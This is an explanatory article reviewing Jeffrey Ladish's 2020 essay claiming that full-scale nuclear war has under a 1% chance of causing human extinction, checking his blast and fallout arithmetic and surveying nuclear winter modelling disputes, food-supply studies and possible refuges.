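# Jeffrey Ladish's "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction" and the ranking of nuclear war against AI risk

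## What did Ladish claim, and why would blast and fallout leave survivors?

*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* is an essay by Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who later led the AI safety group Palisade Research. He published it on 7 November 2020 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, whose members discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time. He argues that some people would very probably survive even if the great powers fired every nuclear weapon they had. He considers three ways such a war might kill everyone: the blast of the explosions, fallout (radioactive particles that return to the ground afterwards), and nuclear winter (years of global cooling caused by soot from burning cities that reaches the stratosphere). He thought that, with existing weapons, only nuclear winter was even "remotely plausible"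 as a cause of extinction.

Ladish had already listed this view first among a hundred short opinions on nuclear war that he published in 2019, with a note that he was writing a post about it. He had hoped to find a co-author and go deeper, especially into the research on nuclear winter, but he kept starting posts without finishing them and eventually published what he had. He wrote that he had met many people, some in the effective altruism movement, who assumed a nuclear war would quite likely kill everyone. In his experience, most people who had looked into the question disagreed, and he wanted to set out their reasons in one place.

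### The claim and its terms

Ladish claims that a full-scale nuclear war has less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction. "Full-scale" means an exchange between major powers, such as the United States, Russia and China, in which each uses its complete arsenal. "Human extinction" means the death of every human being. The 1% is a conditional probability that assumes the war happens. If someone put the chance of such a war this century at 10%, Ladish's ceiling would imply a less than 0.1% chance of extinction from such a war this century.

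The claim also depends on the arsenals of its time, which Ladish put at about 14,000 warheads. By the start of 2026 the total had fallen to about 12,187, held by nine states, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Of those, 9,745 were in military stockpiles; the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count updated for 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling old warheads, but report that the number available for use is rising again.

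Ladish set no time limit, and one reader asked him for one. Without it, it is unclear whether his claim covers a war that wrecks the economy and leaves humanity to die out centuries later. His arguments concern direct extinction risk, the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone through blast, radiation, cold or famine within about a generation. Luisa Rodriguez used the same timeframe in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), where she asked whether the survivors of various disasters would die out.

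Extinction is distinct from civilizational collapse, which is the loss of industrial production, trade and large-scale government over most of the world. It is also narrower than existential catastrophe, which is any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one such event, but so would a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny. Nuclear war therefore also carries an indirect existential risk, the chance that it leads to such a catastrophe later, which Ladish's figure does not cover.

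The classic argument for caring whether a war kills nearly everyone or everyone comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he supposed most people would think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so almost all the human history that could still happen depends on the last 1%. A 99% war in 2020, when 7.8 billion people were alive, would have left 78 million survivors. Whether there are survivors who can rebuild matters greatly to anyone who accepts longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should weigh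 heavily in what we do now.

The essay's title makes the distinction easy to lose. On the EA Forum, one reader objected to the title and the narrow scope. Another agreed, and suggested that Ladish write "directly cause" instead of "cause" and state near the top that he was leaving indirect routes aside. Ladish replied that he did not want anyone to conclude that nuclear war was nothing to worry about, but he kept the title because he thought the comments made the point well enough. A LessWrong survey of the year's posts, *2020 Review Article* (2022), still summed up his view as "nuclear war is unlikely to be an x-risk" (existential risk), which is a much larger claim than the one he had defended.

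He did correct other parts of the text, but not in every copy. In both forum versions, he removed Australia from the regions the blast would spare after a reader pointed out that it hosts missile-tracking stations. The copy on his own site still includes it. On LessWrong, he changed "nuclear war planners" to "some nuclear war planners" in a statement about what they have thought through, after a reader who knew Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* doubted that the American military had ever been so careful.

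Ladish's essay was among the winners of the LessWrong 2020 Review, part of a yearly exercise in which forum members look back at posts that are at least a year old. Members nominated 400 posts. The 121 that received at least one written review went on to a final ballot, in which 211 people cast 2,877 votes, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022). Each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes used disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 used 1 point and a vote of strength 9 used 45, according to *2020 Review: Final Voting* (2022). The organisers later printed the essay with 42 others in a set of books announced in *Book Launch* (2023). The ballot measured what forum members found important. Reviewers and commenters checked the essay and found several problems.

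### The blast calculation

Ladish's case on blast is a piece of arithmetic about area. He supposes that each of 14,000 warheads has a yield of 1 megaton, the energy of a million tonnes of TNT, and takes the damage from Nukemap, an online simulator of nuclear explosions. A 1-megaton warhead burst in the air produces a pressure wave strong enough to knock down most houses out to about 7 km, an area of 155 km². Many people inside that circle would live, but he counts them all as dead. Then

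14,000 × 155 km² = 2.17 million km².

This is about 250 times the area of metropolitan New York. He compares it with the world's urban land, which he takes to be 2% of the Earth's land surface. Two percent of a land surface of 510.1 million km² is 10.2 million km², nearly five times the area the warheads could destroy.

A reader on LessWrong noticed the mistake. The 510 million km² figure is the surface area of the whole planet, including the oceans, while land covers about 149 million km². Two per cent of the land area is just under 3 million km², so the margin shrinks from 4.7 times to about 1.4. All three copies of the essay still contain the wrong figure.

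A margin of 1.4 is thin, but it assumes a yield that is much too high. Ladish himself guessed that the true average was nearer 100 kilotons, a tenth of what he used. The radius at which a blast wave reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, because the energy spreads through a volume. The wrecked area grows with the square of that radius, and so with the yield to the power 2/3. Cutting the yield to a tenth therefore cuts the wrecked area to about 22%, or 33 km² per warhead, and 14,000 such warheads would wreck 0.47 million km².

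The 100-kiloton guess may be too low. The LessWrong user Bucky, a paid reviewer for the 2020 Review, looked up the yields of some actual warheads when reviewing the essay. Bucky found 335 to 350 kilotons for the American W78, 300 or 475 for the W87, 550 to 750 for Russia's R-36 missile, and 100 or 500 for its R-29. Bucky concluded that Ladish's safety factor on yield was about three, not the ten the essay had led readers to expect. But the sample leans towards large weapons, since it leaves out the most common warhead on American submarines, the W76-1, which yields about 90 kilotons. The true figure is probably somewhere between Bucky's and Ladish's. The table shows the calculation for both, and for the 1-megaton case, with percentages giving the share of the world's roughly 3 million km² of urban land.

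| Yield per warhead | Area wrecked by one | 14,000 warheads (2020) | 9,745 usable warheads (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 155 km² | 2.17 million km² (73%) | 1.51 million km² (51%) |
| 350 kilotons | 77 km² | 1.08 million km² (36%) | 0.75 million km² (25%) |
| 100 kilotons | 33 km² | 0.47 million km² (16%) | 0.33 million km² (11%) |

Ladish's conclusion therefore holds despite his error. It also matters little if an average hides a few enormous bombs, a worry that Bucky raised and set aside. The area a bomb wrecks grows more slowly than its yield, so large weapons waste much of their energy. One 10-megaton bomb wrecks about 720 km², while ten 1-megaton bombs wreck 1,550 km².

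These calculations also make the absurd assumption that attackers would spread their warheads evenly over every town on Earth, with no overlaps or failures. Even then, a large part of humanity lives outside cities. Ladish's better argument is that nuclear states threaten only one or a few enemies at a time, and even a war that drew in NATO, Russia and China would give nobody a reason to bomb most of Africa or South America. One reader had heard of war plans that targeted neutral countries so that they could not dominate the world afterwards. Ladish asked for evidence, since the only similar plans he knew of were from the early Cold War, when the US planned to destroy Chinese cities in any war with the Soviet Union. He can't rule out such plans today because current ones are secret, but attacking neutral countries would use warheads on countries that were not going to fight back.

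### The fallout calculation

Fallout is the more serious candidate, because wind carries it far beyond the ruins. Ladish repeats his sum with the area in which radiation would reach 100 rads per hour. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and he takes 400 rads as the dose that kills half of those who receive it. For this he has every warhead explode at ground level, where the fireball sucks up soil and turns it into heavy radioactive dust. He gives each 1-megaton explosion a contaminated area of 8,000 km², and

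14,000 × 8,000 km² = 112 million km².

This is three quarters of the world's land, though Ladish's mistaken figure for land area made it look like about a fifth. The 8,000 km² may be somewhat high, because the Nukemap captions in the essay list 7,080 km² for the 100-rad contour and 1,140 km² for the 1,000-rad contour, and Ladish seems to have added them. If the larger contour already encloses the smaller, the total is 99 million km², or two thirds of all land. The assumed yield matters more, because the area inside a given contour grows roughly in proportion to yield. With 100-kiloton warheads, the total would be closer to 11 million km², about 7 or 8% of the land, which is still more than three times the area of the world's cities. Ladish therefore grants that "in principle" the existing weapons might be enough to kill everyone by radiation.

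Ladish gives several reasons for thinking that they would not do so in practice. Wind lays the dust down in long plumes, heavy in some places and absent in others, and plumes from neighbouring targets overlap. Military planners would reserve ground bursts for hardened targets such as missile silos. They prefer air bursts against cities and industry because an explosion at altitude spreads its pressure wave over a wider area. When the fireball does not touch the ground, the radioactive material stays in fine particles, many of which drift high in the atmosphere until most of their radioactivity has gone. Finally, most of the southern hemisphere lies thousands of kilometres from any likely target, whereas lethal fallout travels hundreds.

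Time does the rest. Fallout is a mixture of many unstable substances. Those that decay quickly give off intense radiation and are soon gone, while those that last for decades give off little at any moment. For the mixture as a whole, civil defence manuals use the rule that the dose rate falls with time to the power −1.2:

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2),

where t is the number of hours since the explosion and R₁ the rate after one hour. Every sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold. A place that starts at 100 rads per hour is down to about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks.

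Adding up the rate over time gives the total dose, which shows that Ladish was cautious. Someone who stood in the open at the edge of the 100-rad contour from the first hour until the end of the second week would absorb about 340 rads, slightly less than the dose he assumes would kill half the people exposed. The dust would actually take several hours to travel that far, and if it arrived after ten hours, the total would be about 160 rads. Deeper inside the plume, at the 1,000-rad contour, the two-week dose in the open would be about 3,400 rads, which nobody survives.

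Shelter can make even heavy fallout survivable. Mass absorbs radiation, and American civil defence planners required a public fallout shelter to cut the dose at least fortyfold. That would reduce 3,400 rads to about 85, which is harmful but far below a lethal dose. Ladish points out that people can build an adequate shelter in a day or two with a shovel, some boards and some earth. Many would fail to do so, or would run out of water and come out too soon, but extinction would require everyone everywhere to fail.

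Bucky found the arguments on blast and radiation "very solid". Governments have tested enough nuclear weapons to know what blast does, and a mistake about the wind would change where the radioactivity lands but not how much there is.

### Reactors, cobalt bombs and Poseidon

A warhead that hit a nuclear power plant or a store of spent fuel could scatter far more radioactive material than any missile can carry, and much of it would stay dangerous for years. Ladish admits that this deserves a longer analysis than he gave it. He argues briefly that even a nuclear explosion would not throw the fuel more than several hundred kilometres, so it would ruin regions but not whole continents.

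Radiological weapons are bombs designed more for lasting contamination than for destruction. The best-known design is the cobalt bomb, a warhead wrapped in ordinary cobalt, which the explosion turns into a radioactive form with a half-life of about five years, too long for anyone to wait out in a trench. No state is publicly known to have such bombs in its arsenal. Ladish argued that they would produce a different kind of fallout but no more of it than ordinary warheads, so an attacker would still have to cover the whole Earth. He thought this would cost about as much as the largest existing arsenals and serve no military purpose.

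One commenter argued that a country whose missiles could no longer get past its enemy's defences, such as Russia or North Korea, might want something like the doomsday machine that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1960, a device that would automatically destroy all human life if anyone attacked its owner. Ladish answered that such a country would get more deterrence for its money from hidden submarines and mobile launchers, which wouldn't kill its own people. This reply is persuasive for rational governments with other options, but weaker for a cornered one. Ladish still put the likelihood of a shift towards long-lasting fallout weapons over the next 70 years at about 3%. He also agreed with a reader that a state might build enough of them to kill most of an enemy's population without threatening all of humanity.

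Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a claimed yield of 100 megatons, is the existing weapon that comes closest. Ladish called it concerning but thought Russia was unlikely to deploy it in large numbers.

### What the calculations leave out

The one real gap in the radiation argument, which Ladish conceded when a reader asked, is long-term harm. He had considered whether radiation would kill people quickly, but "basically didn't at all cover" whether it would kill them slowly through food and water. He had spent four to eight hours looking for a good source, and the only thorough treatment he found was Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He had not covered sterility or birth defects either, though he said he would be surprised if they killed a large share of people's descendants in places far from the explosions.

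Weapons tests offer a rough check for those distant places. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation estimates that governments exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980. The average dose worldwide peaked in 1963 at about 5% of natural background radiation. A war with 14,000 warheads of 100 kilotons would release about three times as much energy as the tests, all at once. Even a dose fifty times the 1963 peak would be only two or three times natural background. Worldwide death from contaminated food therefore looks very unlikely, though this comparison doesn't cover people who had to farm downwind of the targets, where contamination would be far heavier.

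The comparison of areas is also reassuring only while arsenals stay small. At the peak in 1986 there were about 70,300 warheads, which could have flattened more than three times the world's present urban land if each had a yield of 1 megaton. Carl Shulman (2020), a longtime writer on existential risk, made this point in a *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* on the day the essay appeared. He agreed that today's weapons were very unlikely to kill everyone directly. But he calculated that the United States and China could build millions of warheads in about a decade if they spent as large a share of their economies on arms as was normal in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear weapons. A million warheads of 100 kilotons each would flatten 33 million km², more than a fifth of all land. He added that states fighting such a war might also release engineered diseases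 or use drone swarms to attack survivors in bunkers. Ladish accepted the point about larger arsenals and added a passage to the essay limiting his claim to the weapons that existed at the time.

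## Would a nuclear war cause a severe nuclear winter?

Nuclear winter was the only route to extinction that Ladish took seriously. He thought some people would survive even a severe nuclear winter, and he doubted that a war would cause one. He argued that the best-known climate models probably overestimate the cooling, and that war planners know about the danger and can avoid burning cities.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky. A year later, five scientists, including Brian Toon and Carl Sagan, modelled the effect and named it nuclear winter. Ladish guessed that fewer than 15 papers existed on the subject, mostly from one group. That number was too low. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, keeps a web page called *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict* that lists 44 publications since 2007, including opinion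 pieces. But Ladish was right that most of the modern work comes from one group, made up of Robock, Toon and their collaborators. Much of it relies on Toon's estimates of how much soot a burning city produces.

### Why height matters

In Ladish's account, nuclear winter begins when nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The fires merge into firestorms, in which a single column of hot air rises over the burning area and pulls in wind from every side. The column carries soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years, and the ground cools. He treats each step as necessary, so without firestorms there would be no lasting cooling.

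How long soot stays in the atmosphere depends on how high it rises, because rain removes it. Nearly all weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has no rain, and its air hardly mixes vertically because it gets warmer with height. Soot mostly absorbs sunlight, rather than reflecting it as Ladish wrote, so it warms the surrounding air and can keep rising after it leaves the fire.

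### What 150 teragrams of soot would do

Ladish took his severe case from *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), by Robock, Oman and Stenchikov. They used a NASA climate model to simulate ten years of climate, adding 150 million tonnes (150 teragrams, or Tg) of smoke to the upper troposphere over the United States and Russia during one week in May. In the model, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it deep into the stratosphere, and winds spread it around the world. The amount of smoke took 4.6 years to fall to 37% of its starting value, compared with about a week for smoke in the troposphere.

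In the model, the Earth's average surface temperature was 7 to 8 °C below normal for several years and still 4 °C below normal after a decade. For comparison, it was about 5 °C below normal at the depth of the last ice age. Summers cooled by more than 20 °C over large parts of North America, more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia, and about 5 °C at the equator. Nights stayed below freezing for more than a year at the model's grid point in Iowa, and for more than two years at the one in Ukraine. Rain and snowfall dropped by 45% worldwide.

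Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more detailed model in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019). In this model, soot particles stick together, grow and fall sooner, so less than 2 Tg remained after ten years, compared with 19 Tg in the older run. But the larger particles blocked more light while they lasted. The simulated world cooled by more than 8 °C, slightly more than in the older run, and then recovered faster.

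The two studies agree on how soot affects the climate, but neither team calculated how much soot a war would produce. Robock and colleagues chose 150 Tg to match earlier research, in which estimates ranged from 20 to 290 Tg, and estimated that using the whole world arsenal of about 5,000 megatons would produce roughly that much. Coupe and colleagues assigned the same 150 Tg to a war with 4,400 American and Russian warheads of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons, about one-eleventh of the explosive power.

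Robock gave a reason for this in *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016), an interview by Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He said the scenarios of the 1980s hit every target with only a third of the superpowers' weapons, so a much smaller arsenal can still burn the same cities. That is plausible, but it means the 150 Tg figure depends on whether attackers aim at cities and how well those cities burn.

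### Would the soot get high enough?

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged the assumptions about fire, but for a much smaller war. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), by Robock's group, modelled an exchange of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs between India and Pakistan. It assumed 5 Tg of soot and found years of cooling, which Robock later put at about 1.5 °C. The Los Alamos study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), modelled the same war but simulated the fireball and the fire before the climate.

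Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below Robock's figure, but the vast majority of it never rose above 12 km, and rain removed it quickly. They found no nuclear winter, and no significant effect on global temperature after the first five years. When they put 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 km, as Robock's group had done, they got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies, so the two groups disagree more about how high fires carry soot than about how the climate responds to it.

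In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, Hess (2020) compared the Los Alamos assumptions with those of a 2014 study by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a colleague. Both teams used the same climate model.

| | Robock's group (2014 version) | Los Alamos (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Estimates from population density, enough for a firestorm in every target city | A suburb of Atlanta |
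| Fire | Firestorm, as at Hiroshima | Many fires merging, but no firestorm |
| How they set the height of the soot | By assumption, guided by studies of wartime Hamburg and a Canadian wildfire | By simulation, in dry, stable air |
| Starting height | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Time for soot to fall to 37% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen argued in a 2019 comment that Reisner's group had simulated the wrong kind of fire. A firestorm needs light winds and at least about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground. By their calculation, the Atlanta suburb had 0.91 grams over the whole simulated area and 0.14 grams in the central zone, less than a tenth of the load in any of the South Asian city areas they had studied. The simulation also used dry air, which ruled out the clouds that form over big fires and help smoke rise by releasing heat. It covered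 only 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and three colleagues ran the model again with more fuel. Raising the load to 4 grams roughly doubled the soot, but raising it to 72 grams, towards the top of Toon's range for the target cities, only increased the soot sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They conceded that their original study had not produced a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smoulder. They defended the short run by arguing that light material such as paper burns first and produces most of the soot that gets high. They agreed that the question of clouds needed more research.

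Ladish thought both sides made good points but found Reisner's position "more compelling". Robock's group seems to have the better case on the amount of fuel, since an American suburb is a poor stand-in for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. Reisner's group at Los Alamos is more persuasive on how much of the fuel becomes soot. Their model turned all of it into soot, which they thought overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. But they based that range on burning vegetation, and it is unclear how well it applies to cities full of plastics and oil. The historical evidence on whether firestorms would form is also inconclusive, since Hiroshima had one but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills.

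Later studies support parts of each case. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a climate model. According to the news site ZME Science, they found that fires in dense cities would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, close to the Robock group's result, while suburban fires would have little or no effect. The loss of sunlight lasted about four years, instead of the 8 to 15 in earlier work. In *Upper troposphere smoke injection from large areal fires* (2021), Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues varied the weather around a simulated fire. Moisture made the most difference and carried the smoke higher, while faster winds kept it lower. Toon and Bardeen co-wrote the second paper, so it isn't wholly independent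 evidence, but it suggests that the dry air in Reisner's model held the smoke down.

### From a regional war to a full-scale one

Ladish acknowledged that Reisner's group had not published an analysis of a full-scale war, but he thought it was "not hard to extrapolate" that their model would give far less cooling than Robock's in that case too. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a war between the great powers would differ from the regional one in ways that make high smoke more likely.

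The bombs would be larger in a full-scale war. The area a bomb can set alight grows roughly in proportion to its yield. If a 15-kiloton bomb burns 13 km², as at Hiroshima, a 100-kiloton warhead would burn about 87 km², and the fire would be over 10 km across instead of 4 km. According to Hess, clouds over a fire can carry smoke deep into the stratosphere when the fire is more than about 10 km across. The stratosphere also begins lower over the likely targets, at about 11 km at the latitude of Hamburg, compared with 16 to 19 km over India and Pakistan. Reisner himself estimated in 2019 that a significant climatic effect would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region, which a full-scale war could easily include. But his later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce a firestorm, so his doubts do not rest only on the amount of concrete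 in South Asian cities.

Cooling also falls more slowly than the amount of soot. In the 2007 full-scale study, cutting the smoke by two-thirds, from 150 to 50 Tg, only halved the cooling. Even if Robock's group had overstated the soot threefold, the world would still cool by nearly 4 °C.

Smoke can also reach the stratosphere without a firestorm, contrary to Ladish's version of the mechanism. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia sent a few tenths of a teragram of smoke to a height of about 12 km. Coupe and colleagues describe how sunlight then heated the smoke, lifting it above 20 km within a few weeks. Reisner's group had warned that the clouds that lift smoke might also rain it out, but Fromm, Servranckx and colleagues report in *Understanding the critical elements of the pyrocumulonimbus storm* that storm clouds over intense wildfires bring little rain. However, an approaching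 storm helped the Canadian smoke rise, and the amount was a tiny fraction of 150 Tg, so it remains unclear how much soot from a burning city would reach the stratosphere this way.

### The National Academies report

In its defence act for fiscal year 2021, Congress ordered a review of the science. The National Academies published the review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The review committee proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller strategic exchange with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation.

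Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire all their nuclear weapons, an assumption the National Academies report traces to studies from 1975 and 1985. The report's committee thought countries would more likely fire about half, because a government would want to keep weapons in reserve against other countries. The largest war in the report is therefore smaller than Ladish's, and less than half the size of the 4,400-warhead war used for the 150 Tg soot estimate. Firing half as many warheads might not halve the soot, though, if the first ones went to the targets that burn best.

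The committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every one. It considered the climate system fairly well understood, but thought much less was known about how cities burn, what the fires emit and how people would behave during and after a war. It advised modellers to try a range of smoke heights and amounts instead of assuming one, which is a fair criticism of the 150 Tg studies.

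The report cannot settle the dispute because the committee did no modelling of its own, did not connect its scenarios to particular outcomes, and left out fallout, which was outside its remit. The committee recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. In 2026, Robock's collaborators published their model output, which made such work easier.

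### Do the scientists' employers explain the split?

Andrew Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that the disagreement follows institutional lines. Since the 1980s, he writes, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories have generally played it down. If the cooling from burning an enemy's cities would starve the attacker too, a nuclear first strike makes little sense, even if the enemy never fires back. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike credible. He also complains that the laboratories' scientists do not collaborate with civilian researchers, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

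This is a good reason to check the Los Alamos assumptions carefully, but it can't show which of them are wrong. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists can be sound. The Livermore study also doesn't fit his account well, because it came from a weapons laboratory but still found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. Robock's group has its own commitments, since he campaigns for nuclear disarmament and his funders include the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks. Readers can find the errors that matter here, such as too little fuel in one model and an assumed smoke height in the other, in the papers regardless of who funded them.

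A United Nations panel may offer a broader judgement in 2027, when its report on the physical and social effects of nuclear war is due. The General Assembly called for the panel in December 2024, and the report will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel and that the United States abstained.

### What war planners know

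Ladish's other reason for doubt is that the people who choose the targets may avoid cities, which would be a simple way to reduce the risk of nuclear winter. He had spoken to American officials responsible for war planning and found them well aware of the danger. He acknowledged that the plans are secret and that, as far as he knew, they still included striking cities in some circumstances.

TurnTrout, the LessWrong user who cited Ellsberg's memoir against Ladish, was "extremely skeptical". Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner during the Cold War, describes a military that deceived presidents, inflated estimates of Soviet strength to win funding, and let local commanders launch weapons on their own authority. He thought little had changed since. TurnTrout admitted that the book was his only source on the subject.

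Ladish replied that a researcher at RAND, a think tank with a long history of nuclear planning, had more or less told him that planners had studied the problem. He also cited the Los Alamos papers as evidence that they took it seriously. In the same reply, he narrowed his claim to "some" planners, granting that others might have dismissed the risk and that policy might not reflect it at all.

Ladish's two reasons for doubt partly undercut each other, because planners who believe the Los Alamos papers have less reason to spare cities. Sparing cities is also hard because many military and industrial targets lie inside them.

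On the EA Forum, Max Daniel questioned whether planners had much reason to care about nuclear winter. A government that expects to lose all its major cities, or to suffer total defeat, may already regard that as the worst possible outcome. A 1% chance of nuclear winter would alarm someone concerned with all of humanity, but it might be a minor consideration for that government. Daniel added that planners who did care might still believe that only a threat to cities would deter an enemy.

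Bucky, the LessWrong reviewer who had checked the warhead yields, concluded that neither of Ladish's doubts could do much to bring the risk of extinction below 1%. Most of the confidence in a risk that low had to come from the claim that people would survive even a severe nuclear winter.

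## Would anyone survive a severe nuclear winter, and is "below 1%" justified?

Bucky thinks the case for "below 1%" depends on whether some people would survive a severe nuclear winter, a question to which Ladish gave only a few paragraphs. Ladish argued that some farming would remain possible near the equator even with 150 Tg of soot. He expected small groups to seize and guard enough food to last them years, which would give them time to find new sources. He also pointed out that prehistoric humans had already spread through a wider range of climates than almost any other mammal. But he had seen no thorough study of how well people could adapt to such a winter, and he called his view a guess.

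Bucky wrote that these arguments alone would not have been enough, but was convinced by a short interview with the climate scientist Luke Oman, linked in the essay.

### Oman's estimate and the Toba eruption

Oman was one of the three scientists who simulated the 150 Tg case in 2007. In 2012, Carl Shulman asked him how likely this scenario was to leave nobody alive. Oman put the probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He expected the survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little or no fertiliser and fuel.

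Oman reasoned from Toba, a volcano in Indonesia whose eruption about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest humans have lived through. He thought it might have cooled the world about as much, and for about as long, as 150 Tg of soot would. Humans survived it, and their ancestors must have survived many eruptions of that size over tens of millions of years, so the chance of dying out in any one must be small.

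Oman put the chance that a nuclear winter would be materially worse than Toba at 20 to 30% in the northern hemisphere, but only 1 to 5% in the southern. The southern risk is lower because most of the soot would enter the atmosphere over northern countries. Extinction requires people to die out in both hemispheres, so he based his estimate on the south. He assumed that humanity would need 1,000 to 5,000 survivors to recover.

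Oman's highest figure for the chance of a southern winter worse than Toba is 5%. If only such a winter could cause extinction, it would need a one in five chance of killing everyone for the total risk to reach Ladish's 1%. Oman's own range implies a chance of at most one in a hundred.

Oman warned that he had never made such an estimate before and might be wrong. He was most uncertain about how much the Toba eruption had cooled the world. Some researchers believed that the human population had shrunk to a few thousand around that time. If a mild volcanic winter had caused that decline, a nuclear winter would be much more dangerous than he had assumed.

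Recent evidence suggests that the volcanic winter was mild, at least in Africa, and did not nearly wipe out humanity. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where a light and a dark layer usually settle each year. Just above the Toba ash, they found signs of a drought that lasted less than two years and of cooling that probably did not exceed 0.5 °C. They concluded that the eruption was unlikely to have had much effect on people in Africa. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also report that newer evidence counts against a near-extinction.

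This removes Oman's main worry, but also most of his argument. In the 2007 simulation, the equator cooled by about 5 °C, ten times the most likely upper limit at Lake Chala. Surviving Toba is therefore weak evidence that people would survive 150 Tg of soot. One lake cannot show how much the whole world cooled, and the northern continents may have cooled more. But Oman's argument depended on the south, and Lake Chala lies just south of the equator. His estimate may still be about right, but supporting it requires evidence about what people could eat and where they could find it.

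### How much food would be left?

The most detailed estimate comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They ran six amounts of soot through climate, crop and fishery models and calculated how many calories each country would have once its stored food ran out. In the models, more than 5 Tg of soot caused mass food shortages in almost every country, and livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

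In the 150 Tg case, the world would have about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day in the second year, even if people ate all the animal feed fit for humans and wasted nothing at home. The study's threshold for enough food is 1,910. A resting body uses about 1,140, so everyone would eventually starve if the food were shared equally. The same food shared unequally could keep more than half the population alive, which would be terribly unjust but would make extinction less likely.

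The distribution would certainly be unequal. In the same simulation, Australia's production of major crops and sea fish in the second year was 24% higher than normal, presumably because much of its farmland is currently hotter than ideal for wheat.

The model leaves out hardier crop varieties, greenhouses and unusual foods such as seaweed, mushrooms and protein that microbes make from methane, all of which would save lives. But *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, points out that the model also leaves out damage to crops from ultraviolet light. Soot in the stratosphere could let in more of this light by damaging the ozone layer, and researchers disagree about whether the effect would be serious only after the largest wars.

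### Refuges

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents to find out which places would cope best with global catastrophes. Australia did well against the widest range of them. For nuclear winter, the literature also favours New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands, Vanuatu, and parts of South America and southern Africa. The sea keeps islands warmer than continents. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* found that the climate of large islands changed less than that of places on continents at the same latitude, and that the islands with the smallest temperature changes were in the southern hemisphere. Tambora was far weaker than a 150 Tg nuclear winter would be, so it can't show that crops would still grow on those islands.

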